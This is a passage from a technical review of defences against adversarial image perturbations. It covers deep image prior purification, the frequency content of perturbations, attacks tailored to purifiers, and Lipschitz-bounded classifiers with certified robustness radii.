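1. Fit an untrained network to the incoming image x₀, for 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 or 3,000 on ImageNet. Save 200 evenly spaced outputs and classify each one.
2. Ignore the first 50 rounds, and any output that is still too unlike x₀. The measure is structural similarity, which has a maximum of 1, and the threshold is 0.7. Among the remaining outputs, find neighbouring pairs with different labels and keep the last 15 pairs.
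3. Blend the two images in each pair, choosing the proportions so that the classifier scores both labels as nearly equal as possible. The blend x_b then lies on the decision boundary.
4. Move each blend away from the incoming image: x_m = x_b + 0.5(x_b − x₀).
5. Average the shifted images and classify the result.

If the labels never change, the method averages the last 15 outputs and skips the shift.

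The procedure does not identify the correct label, so step 4 relies on a guess about which direction it lies in. If x₀ is adversarial, the wrong class lies towards x₀ and the right one probably lies the other way. If x₀ is clean, the guess is backwards and the shift moves the image away from the right class. The similarity threshold presumably limits this error, because most label changes on a clean image should happen early, while the output is still too blurry to meet the threshold.

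Ding and colleagues compared their method with DIPDefend on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, classified by ResNet-50, and 1,000 ImageNet images, classified by ResNet-101. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the purifier.

| Images | No purifier | DIPDefend | Ding's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 92.9% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | 44.4% | 58.4% | 60.1% |
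| CIFAR-10, PGD at 2/255 | 24.6% | 79.0% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 0% | 73.6% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.9% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet, clean | 90.3% | 73.0% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet, FGSM at 8/255 | 5.8% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| ImageNet, PGD at 8/255 | 0% | 49.1% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 70.5% | 82.7% |

Ding's method does much better than DIPDefend on ImageNet, including on clean images, where it loses about 6 points of accuracy and DIPDefend loses 17. These are the best results a deep image prior defence had produced, though a trained compression network called ComDefend did better against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10, with 86.4%. Very small perturbations do not require rebuilding the image so drastically.

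Two patterns in the table are odd for a robustness test. On CIFAR-10, Ding's method classified images under PGD at 2/255 slightly more accurately than clean ones. The difference is only 19 images in 1,000, but it is consistent with step 4, which helps on adversarial inputs and hurts on clean ones. Also, PGD reduces the undefended classifier's accuracy much more than FGSM does, yet after purification PGD images are much easier to classify than FGSM images. A likely reason is that PGD fits its perturbation closely to one classifier and one exact image, so a modest change to the image weakens the attack. FGSM's perturbation is cruder and depends less on the exact image. If so, the purifier's high scores against PGD are partly due to the attack being designed for the unpurified image. Ding and colleagues tested defence-aware attacks separately.

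Accuracy still depended on the stopping point, though less than in earlier methods. Against PGD at 8/255, a medium-sized network scored between 74% and 79% for runs of 500 to 1,500 rounds. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 76% to 69% with a small network and never exceeded 73% with a large one. The purified images also worked for a classifier that was not used to make them. Reconstructions guided by Inception-v3 scored 81% on ResNet-50, compared with 76% for DIPDefend.

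### When a larger budget seems to help

If the right number of rounds depends on the strength of the attack, a defender could try to estimate that strength first. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy*, did this with an algorithm that measures noise in the smoother patches of an image. Images below a threshold get light JPEG compression and a mirror flip. Images above it first go through 400 rounds of deep image prior, then get the compression and flip to counter the remaining perturbation.

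On 8,850 ImageNet images that ResNet-152 had classified correctly, this method kept 94% accuracy without an attack, compared with 79% for DIPDefend, probably mostly because clean images don't go through the full reconstruction. It ran in about 14 seconds, compared with 31 for DIPDefend and 53 for plain deep image prior with 900 rounds. Against FGSM at 16/255, its accuracy was 32%, compared with 14% for DIPDefend.

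The results for BIM are harder to take at face value:

| Budget (BIM) | No purifier | DIPDefend | Grading by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 61% | 68% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 71% | 78% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 59% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 77% | 84% |

Both defences have their highest measured accuracy at the largest budget. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change each value by 16 steps may also change it by only 2. The measured figures can rise only because the attack, BIM, does not search for perturbations that defeat the whole system. The perturbations found at 2/255 are also allowed at 16/255, so at most 61% of these images can be robust under DIPDefend at 16/255, even though the test at that budget gave 77%.

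Zhu and colleagues also tested attacks made without access to the target classifier. They computed perturbations on ResNet-152 and applied them to images for the older VGG19. These attacks were weaker than those on ResNet-152, but DIPDefend removed less of their effect. FGSM at 4/255 left VGG19 with 48% accuracy, which DIPDefend raised to only 50%, although VGG19 scored 86% on purified clean images. PGD at the same budget left 62%, which DIPDefend raised to 66%. At 8/255, the gain against PGD was much larger, from 42% to 65%.

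Perturbations that still work on an unfamiliar network have to depend less on the details of any one classifier, and some seem to survive the reconstruction for the same reason. The defence performs considerably worse against these transferred perturbations than against a white-box attack that ignores the purifier. They are also a more realistic test, since an attacker who cannot see the defence often cannot see the classifier's weights either.

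### The 2025 comparison

Later work has mostly treated deep image prior as a baseline or a component. Dun-Ming Huang's course project, *Incremental Deep Image Prior for Continual Adversarial Defense* (2025), tried to make it more practical. DIPDefend trains a new network for each image, whereas Huang used one network for a sequence of 50 attacked images. The network was fitted to each new image with a penalty for changing its earlier reconstructions. Over five such sequences, with PGD attacks computed against an undefended ResNet-50, the single network restored the original label about as often as separate DIPDefend networks did. Each image still took at least 1,200 iterations, and Huang kept DIPDefend's stopping rule.

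*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a purifier called TNP that, like deep image prior, needs no training data. Like other tensor network methods, it compresses an image into a chain of small arrays and rebuilds the image from them. TNP starts from a shrunken copy of the image, where averaging has blurred the perturbation, and adds detail in stages while keeping the result close to the coarser version.

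Lin and colleagues tested several purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images perturbed by AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column gives the PSNR between a clean image and its reconstruction, so higher values mean a closer copy.

| Purifier | Clean images | AutoAttack images | Closeness of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | 0% | – |
| Tensor ring | 94.34% | 0.98% | 40.58 dB |
| Deep image prior | 90.43% | 38.28% | 32.13 dB |
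| Masked autoencoder | 88.28% | 1.56% | 26.90 dB |
| Tensor train | 87.30% | 36.13% | 31.14 dB |
| Quantised tensor train | 84.57% | 51.56% | 29.49 dB |
| TNP | 82.23% | 55.27% | 29.06 dB |

For most methods in the table, a closer copy keeps more of both the picture and the perturbation. Deep image prior is in the middle of this trade-off and does slightly better than the plain tensor train on both kinds of image. The masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden patches of a picture, is an exception. It made the least faithful copies and still let nearly every attack through, so losing detail is evidently not enough to remove a perturbation.

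The 38.28% is far below the 73.6% that DIPDefend scored against PGD at the same budget in Ding's tests. The classifiers and attacks differ, but the stopping point may explain much of the gap. Lin and colleagues do not report how they chose it, though their measurements suggest it was late. When a perturbation uses its whole budget, the PSNR between the attacked and clean images is about 30.1 dB. The PSNR between the deep image prior outputs and the attacked images averaged 32.5 dB. Higher values mean closer images, so the outputs were probably closer to the attacked images than the clean images were. An earlier stop would probably have reduced the accuracy on clean images and raised the accuracy under attack.

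Interpreting these numbers depends just as much on whether AutoAttack ran through the purifiers. Lin and colleagues give the attack's budgets and the number of images, but do not state that its gradients or queries passed through any purifier. The computing time required makes this unlikely. TNP takes 12.39 seconds to purify one CIFAR-10 image. In a separate PGD test, they used 200 steps with 20 gradient samples at each step, which would require 4,000 purifications per image if the attack included the purifier. This would take almost 14 hours for one image and about 294 days for all 512, processed one at a time on a single processor. Batching would shorten this, and an approximation could avoid much of it, but they describe neither. The 38.28% is best read as a result under defence-unaware attack, even though AutoAttack produced it.

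*Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (2020) also uses deep image prior outside ordinary object recognition, with a classifier that has only two classes.

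## Whether an untrained network leaves adversarial perturbations out

The accuracies measured so far are only indirect evidence that an untrained network reproduces adversarial perturbations late. A classifier may label a purified image correctly because the network left the perturbation out, or because the reconstruction changed the image enough to stop the perturbation from working, even though most of it remains. The difference matters because an attacker can make a perturbation less sensitive to small changes in the image. This could help in the second case but not in the first, because the network's early output would still leave out patterns that it fits late.

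### Right at first, then wrong again

An untrained network could plausibly leave adversarial perturbations out because those from common attacks resemble noise. In *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019) describe the perturbations from FGSM and its iterative versions as high-frequency speckle.

The order in which labels appear during fitting also supports the idea that an untrained network leaves adversarial perturbations out at first. Lin, Pfister and Zhang (2019), in *White-Box Adversarial Defense via Self-Supervised Data Estimation*, fitted an untrained network to an attacked image and gave its successive outputs to a ResNet-50 classifier. The correct class regained the top score, then lost it as the network fitted the attacked image more closely. While the label was correct, the output was always closer to the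 clean image than to the attacked one.

That distance says something about the perturbation itself. Let δ be the perturbation and e the difference between the output and the clean image. In Euclidean distance, the output is closer to the clean image exactly when

‖e‖² < ‖e − δ‖², or equivalently ⟨e, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖² < ½

The ratio on the right measures how much of the perturbation the output contains, so the output contained less than half of it. This holds only roughly, because they plotted Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute differences), and only for one example image. Half a perturbation can also be enough to fool a classifier. When Ding and colleagues attacked their undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD, halving the maximum perturbation from 8/255 to 4/255 raised its accuracy only from 0% to 1.9%.

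A plain low-pass filter produces the same rise and fall in accuracy. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from attacked CIFAR-10 images, then gradually restored them. The accuracy of convolutional classifiers rose to about 40%, then fell to 0% once all the frequencies had returned. With only the lowest frequencies present, the classifiers did about equally well on attacked and clean images. An untrained network would behave in much the same way if it acts like a filter that lets through higher frequencies with each round. The filter's 40% is well below the 73.6% that DIPDefend reached against PGD at the same budget, perhaps because an untrained network keeps edges that a filter blurs, though the classifiers also differ.

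Kattamis and colleagues tested whether early outputs drop "non-robust" features, which predict the class but mean nothing to people. They used two modified versions of CIFAR-10, one built from these features and one from features that survive attack. If early outputs do drop non-robust features, confidence in the true class should develop differently on the two sets. For the robust images, confidence peaked before it settled, while for the non-robust images it dipped first, but the team calls the effect "very subtle".

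### The frequency content of perturbations

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, examined whether adversarial perturbations cover all frequencies evenly, as random noise does. They ran PGD on every test image and averaged the frequency content of the perturbations that succeeded. Perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had their energy spread evenly across all frequencies, so they had far more high-frequency content than photographs do. When the classifier was adversarially trained, the energy was concentrated at low frequencies, as in natural images. A purifier placed before an adversarially trained classifier should therefore remove less of the perturbation, which makes combining the two defences less attractive.

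The frequencies that most affect a classifier also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which of 64 cosine patterns, from smooth to rapidly varying, most affected a classifier's output under PGD. On CIFAR-10, these were high-frequency patterns for ordinarily trained models and lower-frequency patterns for adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, low to middle frequencies had the most effect even with ordinary training.

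Maiya and colleagues trained classifiers on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed. Accuracy dropped by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. This suggests that ImageNet classifiers rely much more on low frequencies than the other classifiers do, which gives an attacker more to exploit at those frequencies.

The purification results fit this pattern. At 8/255, DIPDefend's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on PGD images than on clean images for CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower for ImageNet. Frequency is only one possible reason for the larger gap on ImageNet, since ImageNet classifiers are also easier to fool.

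Later studies mostly place perturbations somewhere in the middle of the frequency range. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) tested four convolutional networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It split the images with wavelets, short wave patterns of different sizes, and found the perturbations mainly in the upper part of the low-frequency range. No wavelet it tried separated them completely from the picture. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the distribution to both the dataset and the model's bias towards certain frequencies, and reports that CIFAR perturbations do harm at both low and high frequencies.

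The premise seems harder to support for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Chen and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies caused most of the transformers' loss of accuracy under attack. Even with the higher frequencies filtered out, transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Most tests of deep image prior defences have used convolutional classifiers, so they may overstate how well the method would protect a transformer.

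Some evidence for the premise is weaker than it seems. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that perturbations barely change the strength of an image's low frequencies. But these frequencies are so strong in photographs that even a perturbation spread evenly across all frequencies would change them by only a small proportion, and the classifier may still react to that change.

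### What early stopping lets through

Most of these measurements show which frequencies a perturbation occupies when the attack can use all of them, but an attacker can also use only low ones. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found leading ImageNet defences roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models, which suggests that their apparent robustness depended on attacks being high-frequency. Yin and colleagues make the same point about JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defence because it discards fine detail. The ordinary classifiers they tested were sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies.

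Results on models that handle both images and text are mixed. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found low-frequency attacks inefficient against CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low- and high-frequency PGD attacks had almost the same success rate against vision-language models, at 79% and 82% respectively for perturbations of 8/255. Different models and different cutoffs between low and high frequencies could explain the disagreement.

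The linear example shows how much the attacker's choice can matter. After 100 rounds, the output contained 99.4% of the fast component and 4.9% of the slow one. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the classifier's score by gᵀδ, where g is the gradient, and let a be the share of g's energy that lies in the fast component. An ordinary ℓ2 attack points δ along g, so each component contributes to the effect in proportion to its share of the energy. Purification leaves this fraction of the effect:

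0.994a + 0.049(1 − a)

An attack that uses the same budget on the fast component alone has a smaller effect before purification, √a times that of the ordinary attack, but purification only reduces it to 0.994√a. The table gives both as percentages of the ordinary attack's effect without a purifier.

| Gradient energy in the fast component | Effect left, ordinary perturbation | Effect left, fast component only |
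|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% |
| 50% | 52% | 70% |

If an ordinary attack has four times the effect needed to fool the classifier without purification, it must keep at least 25% of that effect to succeed after purification. In the middle row, the ordinary perturbation fails this test, while the perturbation of the same length built from the fast component succeeds. Real classifiers and networks are not linear, so the percentages are only illustrative. However, they show how a purifier could stop every ordinary attack in a test and still be easy to defeat, for instance with an attack computed through the purifier and classifier together.

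### Perturbations made with a deep image prior

Gittings and colleagues built perturbations with the kind of structure that the prior favours. They fitted an untrained network to a clean image x, as in restoration, but added a second goal to the loss:

A(f_θ(z)) + λ‖f_θ(z) − x‖², with λ = 10⁻⁵

The term A is small when the classifier assigns the network's output to a randomly chosen wrong class, and the other term keeps the output close to the original image. The adversarial image is therefore the output of an untrained network after fitting.

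That alone proves little, because a large enough network can eventually produce almost any image. The path that optimisation takes to the image matters more. In the linear model, one step on the term A changes the output by −ηJJᵀg, where g is now the gradient of A with respect to the image. Along each pattern wᵢ, the change is g's component multiplied by the rate rᵢ. If g is equally large along two patterns whose rates differ by a factor of 100, the perturbation grows 100 times faster along the fast one. The perturbation should therefore consist mostly of patterns that a purifier of similar design fits early. Gittings and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, so this ratio would not hold exactly.

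They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images by rotating, resizing or compressing the adversarial images before classification. For comparison, they ran several other attacks, including DeepFool, which looks for a short route across the decision boundary, and an iterative FGSM with a budget large enough to be plainly visible. These are the shares of images that the VGG-19 classifier got wrong:

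| Attack | Unchanged | Rotated by up to 0.5° | Resized by up to 0.5% | JPEG at 80% quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 100% | 45% | 65% | 63% |
| DeepFool | 98% | 37% | 48% | 57% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Visible FGSM | 100% | 76% | 84% | 99% |

The deep image prior perturbations survived these changes far better than Carlini–Wagner ones, but they were easier to see. In a study with 500 judgements per comparison, people found them more visible than Carlini–Wagner perturbations 78% of the time and more visible than DeepFool's 59% of the time. The attacks did not use the same perturbation budget, so some of the added robustness may come from larger perturbations.

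Gittings and colleagues did not test their adversarial images against deep image prior purification. Their attack gives a good reason to doubt that a network always fits perturbations late, but their results don't show how early a new network would reproduce these particular perturbations. A simple test would be to fit a new network to each adversarial image and record the label after every hundred rounds.

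The nearest evidence comes from a trained prior. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) shaped perturbations with part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the results were mostly low-frequency. Against purification defences, their attack succeeded up to 34.3 percentage points more often than earlier attacks. Those defences used trained networks, and an untrained network may let through different patterns.

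### Perturbations made for untrained reconstruction

Medical imaging provides a direct test of whether someone can tailor a perturbation to an untrained network. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the frequencies of an image, and a faster scan records only some of them. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) studied four methods of reconstructing images from scans accelerated fourfold. One was ConvDecoder, an untrained network fitted to the incomplete measurements of a single scan.

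They looked for a small change z to the measurements y that would spoil the reconstruction. Computing gradients through the whole fitting process is expensive, so they ran the attack and the fitting together. In simplified form, they minimised

½‖y + z − A f_θ‖² − β‖f_θ − x‖²

over both z and the network's weights, where A is now the measurement process, f_θ the network's output and x the true image. The first term keeps the output consistent with the altered measurements, and the second rewards distance from the true image. They then discarded that output and ran an ordinary reconstruction from y + z to measure the damage.

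Darestani and colleagues searched for worst-case perturbations to the measurements of 10 knee images, allowing perturbations up to 8% of the length of the measurements. Changing every value of an image by 8/255, when its typical value is 0.5, is a perturbation of about 6% of the image's length. As the perturbations grew, reconstructions got worse for the untrained network, ConvDecoder, and also for two trained networks and a classical method that uses no neural network. ConvDecoder seemed slightly more robust than the others, but they warn against ranking the methods, because the search may have come closer to the worst case for some than for others.

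The experiments measured reconstruction error, not class labels. Most of the measurements were missing, so a small error could grow as the network filled in the gaps. In purification, the network receives the complete image, and early stopping in the linear model only shrinks each component. A purifier of this kind therefore fails by letting the perturbation through, not by amplifying it.

An earlier study tested classical reconstruction with perturbations made for neural networks and concluded that it was stable. Darestani and colleagues also found that such perturbations did it little harm, but perturbations made for the classical method damaged it considerably and had only a mild effect on one of the trained networks. Testing a purifier only with perturbations made for the classifier alone could likewise make the purifier seem more robust than it is.

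## What a bounded Lipschitz constant guarantees, and what it costs

Every accuracy figure for deep image prior under attack depends on which attack the researchers ran. A bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant instead certifies a length below which no perturbation can change the classification, whatever the attacker knows. Calculating that length requires only the classifier's margin on the image and an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The hard part is training a network whose constant is small enough, and whose margins are large enough, for the certified length to be useful.

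### From a slope to a safe radius

A function F is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant, the steepest average slope between any two points. The line 3x has constant 3 and |x| has constant 1, while x² has none, because it keeps getting steeper. The constant depends on how one measures length, and below both lengths are ℓ2 unless another norm is named. If the inequality only has to hold for inputs in a certain region, the smallest L that works is the local constant for that region. It is never larger than the global one.

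A classifier's predicted class jumps from one value to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The constant applies to the logits, which change continuously. Suppose the classifier chooses class y with margin m, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ that changes the logit vector by d.

1. The Lipschitz bound gives ‖d‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.
2. The lead of y over another class j changes by d_y − d_j. A change d of fixed length reduces this lead most if it lowers y and raises j by equal amounts and leaves the other logits alone. The lead then falls by √2 · ‖d‖₂.
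3. The lead was at least m, so y stays ahead as long as √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ < m.

No perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L) can therefore change the decision. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, this radius is 0.354. The image would be certified at 36/255 (0.141), the most common benchmark radius for these certificates, and at 72/255 (0.282), but not at 108/255 (0.424). The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general ℓp norms. In ℓ∞, the factor √2 becomes 2, because the logits of both classes can move by the full amount.

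A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness, because the certified radius also depends on the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every logit by ten makes both the margin and the constant ten times larger, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24.

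Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes can give a larger radius. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) divides the lead over each rival class by the Lipschitz constant of that lead and takes the smallest result. If the last layer computes each logit from its own row of weights, the constant for classes y and j is at most the bound for all earlier layers times the distance between the two rows. That distance is √2 for perpendicular rows of length 1, as in the simple formula. It is smaller when the rows are more alike, which makes the radius larger.

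### An ℓ2 radius in brightness steps

Most of these certificates use the ℓ2 norm, while the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. This is more than 12 times the benchmark radius of 0.141, so a certificate at that radius does not cover the attack. The table shows the margin that a 1-Lipschitz network needs for several radii, and how large a change each radius allows if the attacker spreads it evenly over the image.

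| ℓ2 radius | Margin needed with L = 1 | Even change to all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 = 0.141 | 0.20 | 0.65 brightness steps |
| 72/255 = 0.282 | 0.40 | 1.3 steps |
| 108/255 = 0.424 | 0.60 | 1.9 steps |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4.6 steps |
| 1.74 | 2.46 | 8 steps |

At a radius of 36/255, the certificate covers a change of 36 steps to a single value, or of one step to 1,296 of the 3,072 values, but not of one step to all of them. When every value changes by the same amount, a given radius covers a smaller change per value on a larger image. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 1 covers a change of only 0.66 steps to every value.

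### Bounding a whole network

The certificate remains valid with any upper bound on L, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, together they stretch distances by at most a factor of 6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. ReLU has constant 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. A ReLU network's constant is therefore at most the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms.

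This product is usually too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most. For example, a network with two inputs might have a first layer that doubles the first number and halves the second, then a ReLU, then a second layer that does the opposite. The whole network applies ReLU to its input, so its constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the bound is over a million and the constant is still 1.

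In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) measured the gap on small networks by computing their exact Lipschitz constants. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, and its constant is the largest spectral norm among these linear pieces. The algorithm repeatedly splits the space into smaller regions and discards any whose upper bound is below the largest value found so far.

| Task of the ReLU network | Product bound | Exact constant | Time for exact value |
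|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value (average of 20) | 3.12 | 1.15 | 0.03 seconds |
| Age of abalone | 14.27 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Wine quality | 5.86 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Bicycle hire | 30,848 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |

With the exact constant, certified radii would be 1.3 to 3.4 times larger. But computing it took almost 11 hours for the bicycle network, which has only 44 hidden neurons, and image classifiers are far too large for exact computation. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids a rapid growth in computing time in the worst cases.

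Local Lipschitz constants can also increase the certified radius. For a larger wine network, Splittgerber found a global constant of 4.23 in about six minutes, and a local constant of 3.32 in five seconds for inputs within 0.1 of zero in every coordinate. Using the local constant would increase the certified radius by 27%, but the certificate would hold only for perturbations that stay within that region, and other inputs would need their own calculations.

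Fazlyab and colleagues tighten the product bound at a cost low enough for training. The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU's slope never exceeds 1 in size, so it would be the same if the slope could be −1. In fact the slope is always between 0 and 1. Writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 makes use of this, because the first half is linear and the two weight matrices can be multiplied before taking the norm. For two layers with matrices V and W, the new bound is

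½‖WV‖ + ½‖W‖·‖V‖

In the two-input example, this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, which is better than 4 but still well above the true constant of 1.

### The trouble with |x|

Part of the difficulty is that keeping a network's product bound small limits what the network can compute. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) first proved that a small Lipschitz constant does not itself rule out a good classifier. If any two examples from different classes are more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies every example correctly under all perturbations shorter than c/2.

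They construct the function directly for two classes. It equals 1 at each positive example and −1 at each negative one, and moves towards zero with slope 2/c as the input moves away, reaching zero at distance c/2. Because examples of opposite classes are more than c apart, the regions around them where the function is nonzero never overlap. With more classes, one such function separates each class from the rest.

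For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, Huster and colleagues found the nearest image of another class at least 4.58 away in ℓ2 and 0.392 away in ℓ∞. In principle, a classifier could therefore have a certified radius of half that distance on those images, which is 2.29 in ℓ2 (16 times the usual benchmark) or 50/255 in ℓ∞. This is weak evidence about real classifiers, because the function that achieves these radii memorises its examples. It gives a score of zero to any new image that is not close to one of them, and Huster and colleagues expect it to generalise poorly. But the networks they trained had similar certificates on training and test images, so the immediate problem seemed to be that the networks could not fit even the training data with large margins.

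Huster and colleagues' second proof gives a reason, using the function |x|. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, and a small ReLU network computes it exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In ℓ∞, the norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so the product bound is 2. They proved that no ReLU network computing |x| has a product bound below 2, however deep it is.

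The proof tracks a quantity called intrinsic variability. For a function of one variable, it is the total amount by which the slope changes from left to right, plus the size of the slope at each far end.

- A straight line with slope w has an intrinsic variability of 2|w|, since its slope never changes.
- Applying ReLU to a function never increases it.
- A weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their variabilities, using the absolute values of the weights. A layer can therefore multiply the largest variability by at most its ℓ∞ norm.

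A ReLU network with product bound k thus has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so its intrinsic variability is 4 and k must be at least 2. The minimum k grows as a function oscillates more. The slope of sin(x) changes by 4 over each full wave, so each extra wave raises the minimum k by 2, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is always 1.

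Huster and colleagues' extension of this limit to ℓ2 relies on the false assumption that a matrix's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. A column of two ones is a counterexample, with an ℓ2 norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves the ℓ2 case separately. It shows that a network must be linear if its slope has size 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and the activation, like ReLU, never decreases and acts on each number separately. Networks with such weights and activations therefore cannot represent |x|.

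Both results concern the product bound rather than ReLU networks in general. Splittgerber's unconstrained ReLU networks learned |x| well, with an average true Lipschitz constant of 1.15. But their average product bound was 3.12, so any certified radius based on it would have been almost three times too small. Since a training method has to update its bound at every step, and the product takes little compute, most designers have changed the network to suit the bound.

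### Layers that preserve length

Anil and colleagues traced the problem to gradients that shrink as they pass back through the network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient, so none can restore length lost in another. ReLU sets the gradient to zero wherever its input is negative. To preserve the gradient's full length, the network has to keep its ReLU inputs positive, where ReLU returns them unchanged.

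GroupSort is an activation function that can replace ReLU. It divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length, but it is not linear because the order depends on the input. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin.

The function |x| illustrates the difference. The first layer can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x.

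- ReLU keeps whichever number is positive and replaces the other with zero. To treat positive and negative x alike, the second layer has to give both numbers the same weight, which is at most 1/√2 if the layer has norm 1. It can then recover only |x|/2.
- MaxMin returns (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). A second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combines the two numbers into |x|.

Both layers in the MaxMin version have norm 1, so the product bound is also 1 and exactly matches the true constant.

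The weights need a similar property. Capping a matrix's largest singular value at 1 allows the others to be much smaller, and the parts of a signal that lie along the corresponding directions shrink as they pass through the layers. The singular values of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with capped weights has slope 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices can be replaced with ones whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function the network computes.

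"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" tested how much of the allowed slope networks with different activations could use, by training them to approximate cones with slope 1. The best possible score was 1. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU scored 0.46, MaxMin 0.72 and a version that sorts the whole layer 1.00. On MNIST, with the Lipschitz constant limited to 10, the steepest slope measured was close to 10 in the GroupSort network and about 8 in the ReLU network.

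Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but their proof constrains the layers after the first in ℓ∞. They left open whether the same is true when every layer is constrained in ℓ2, the constraint most certificates rely on. More recently, Brau and colleagues reported that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if each layer adds its output to its input (a residual connection). They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with more than two classes need.

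### Training a 1-Lipschitz classifier

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Some methods add a training penalty for departures from orthogonality, but this does not guarantee that the weights become orthogonal. A stricter approach is to let gradient descent adjust unconstrained parameters and compute an orthogonal matrix from them. In two dimensions, the parameter can be an angle t, because rotation by any angle gives an orthogonal matrix. For larger matrices, the method can compute the matrix exponential exp(A), which is orthogonal if A equals minus its transpose.

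Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because orthogonal filters do not guarantee an orthogonal convolution. One solution is to apply a Fourier transform to the image, so that the convolution becomes a separate small matrix at each frequency, and to make each matrix orthogonal. Every layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

A third approach updates the orthogonal matrices themselves. It removes the part of each gradient step that would break orthogonality, then moves along the curved set of orthogonal matrices. According to Brau and colleagues, no known method of this kind works directly on convolution filters.

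Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Some replacements have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

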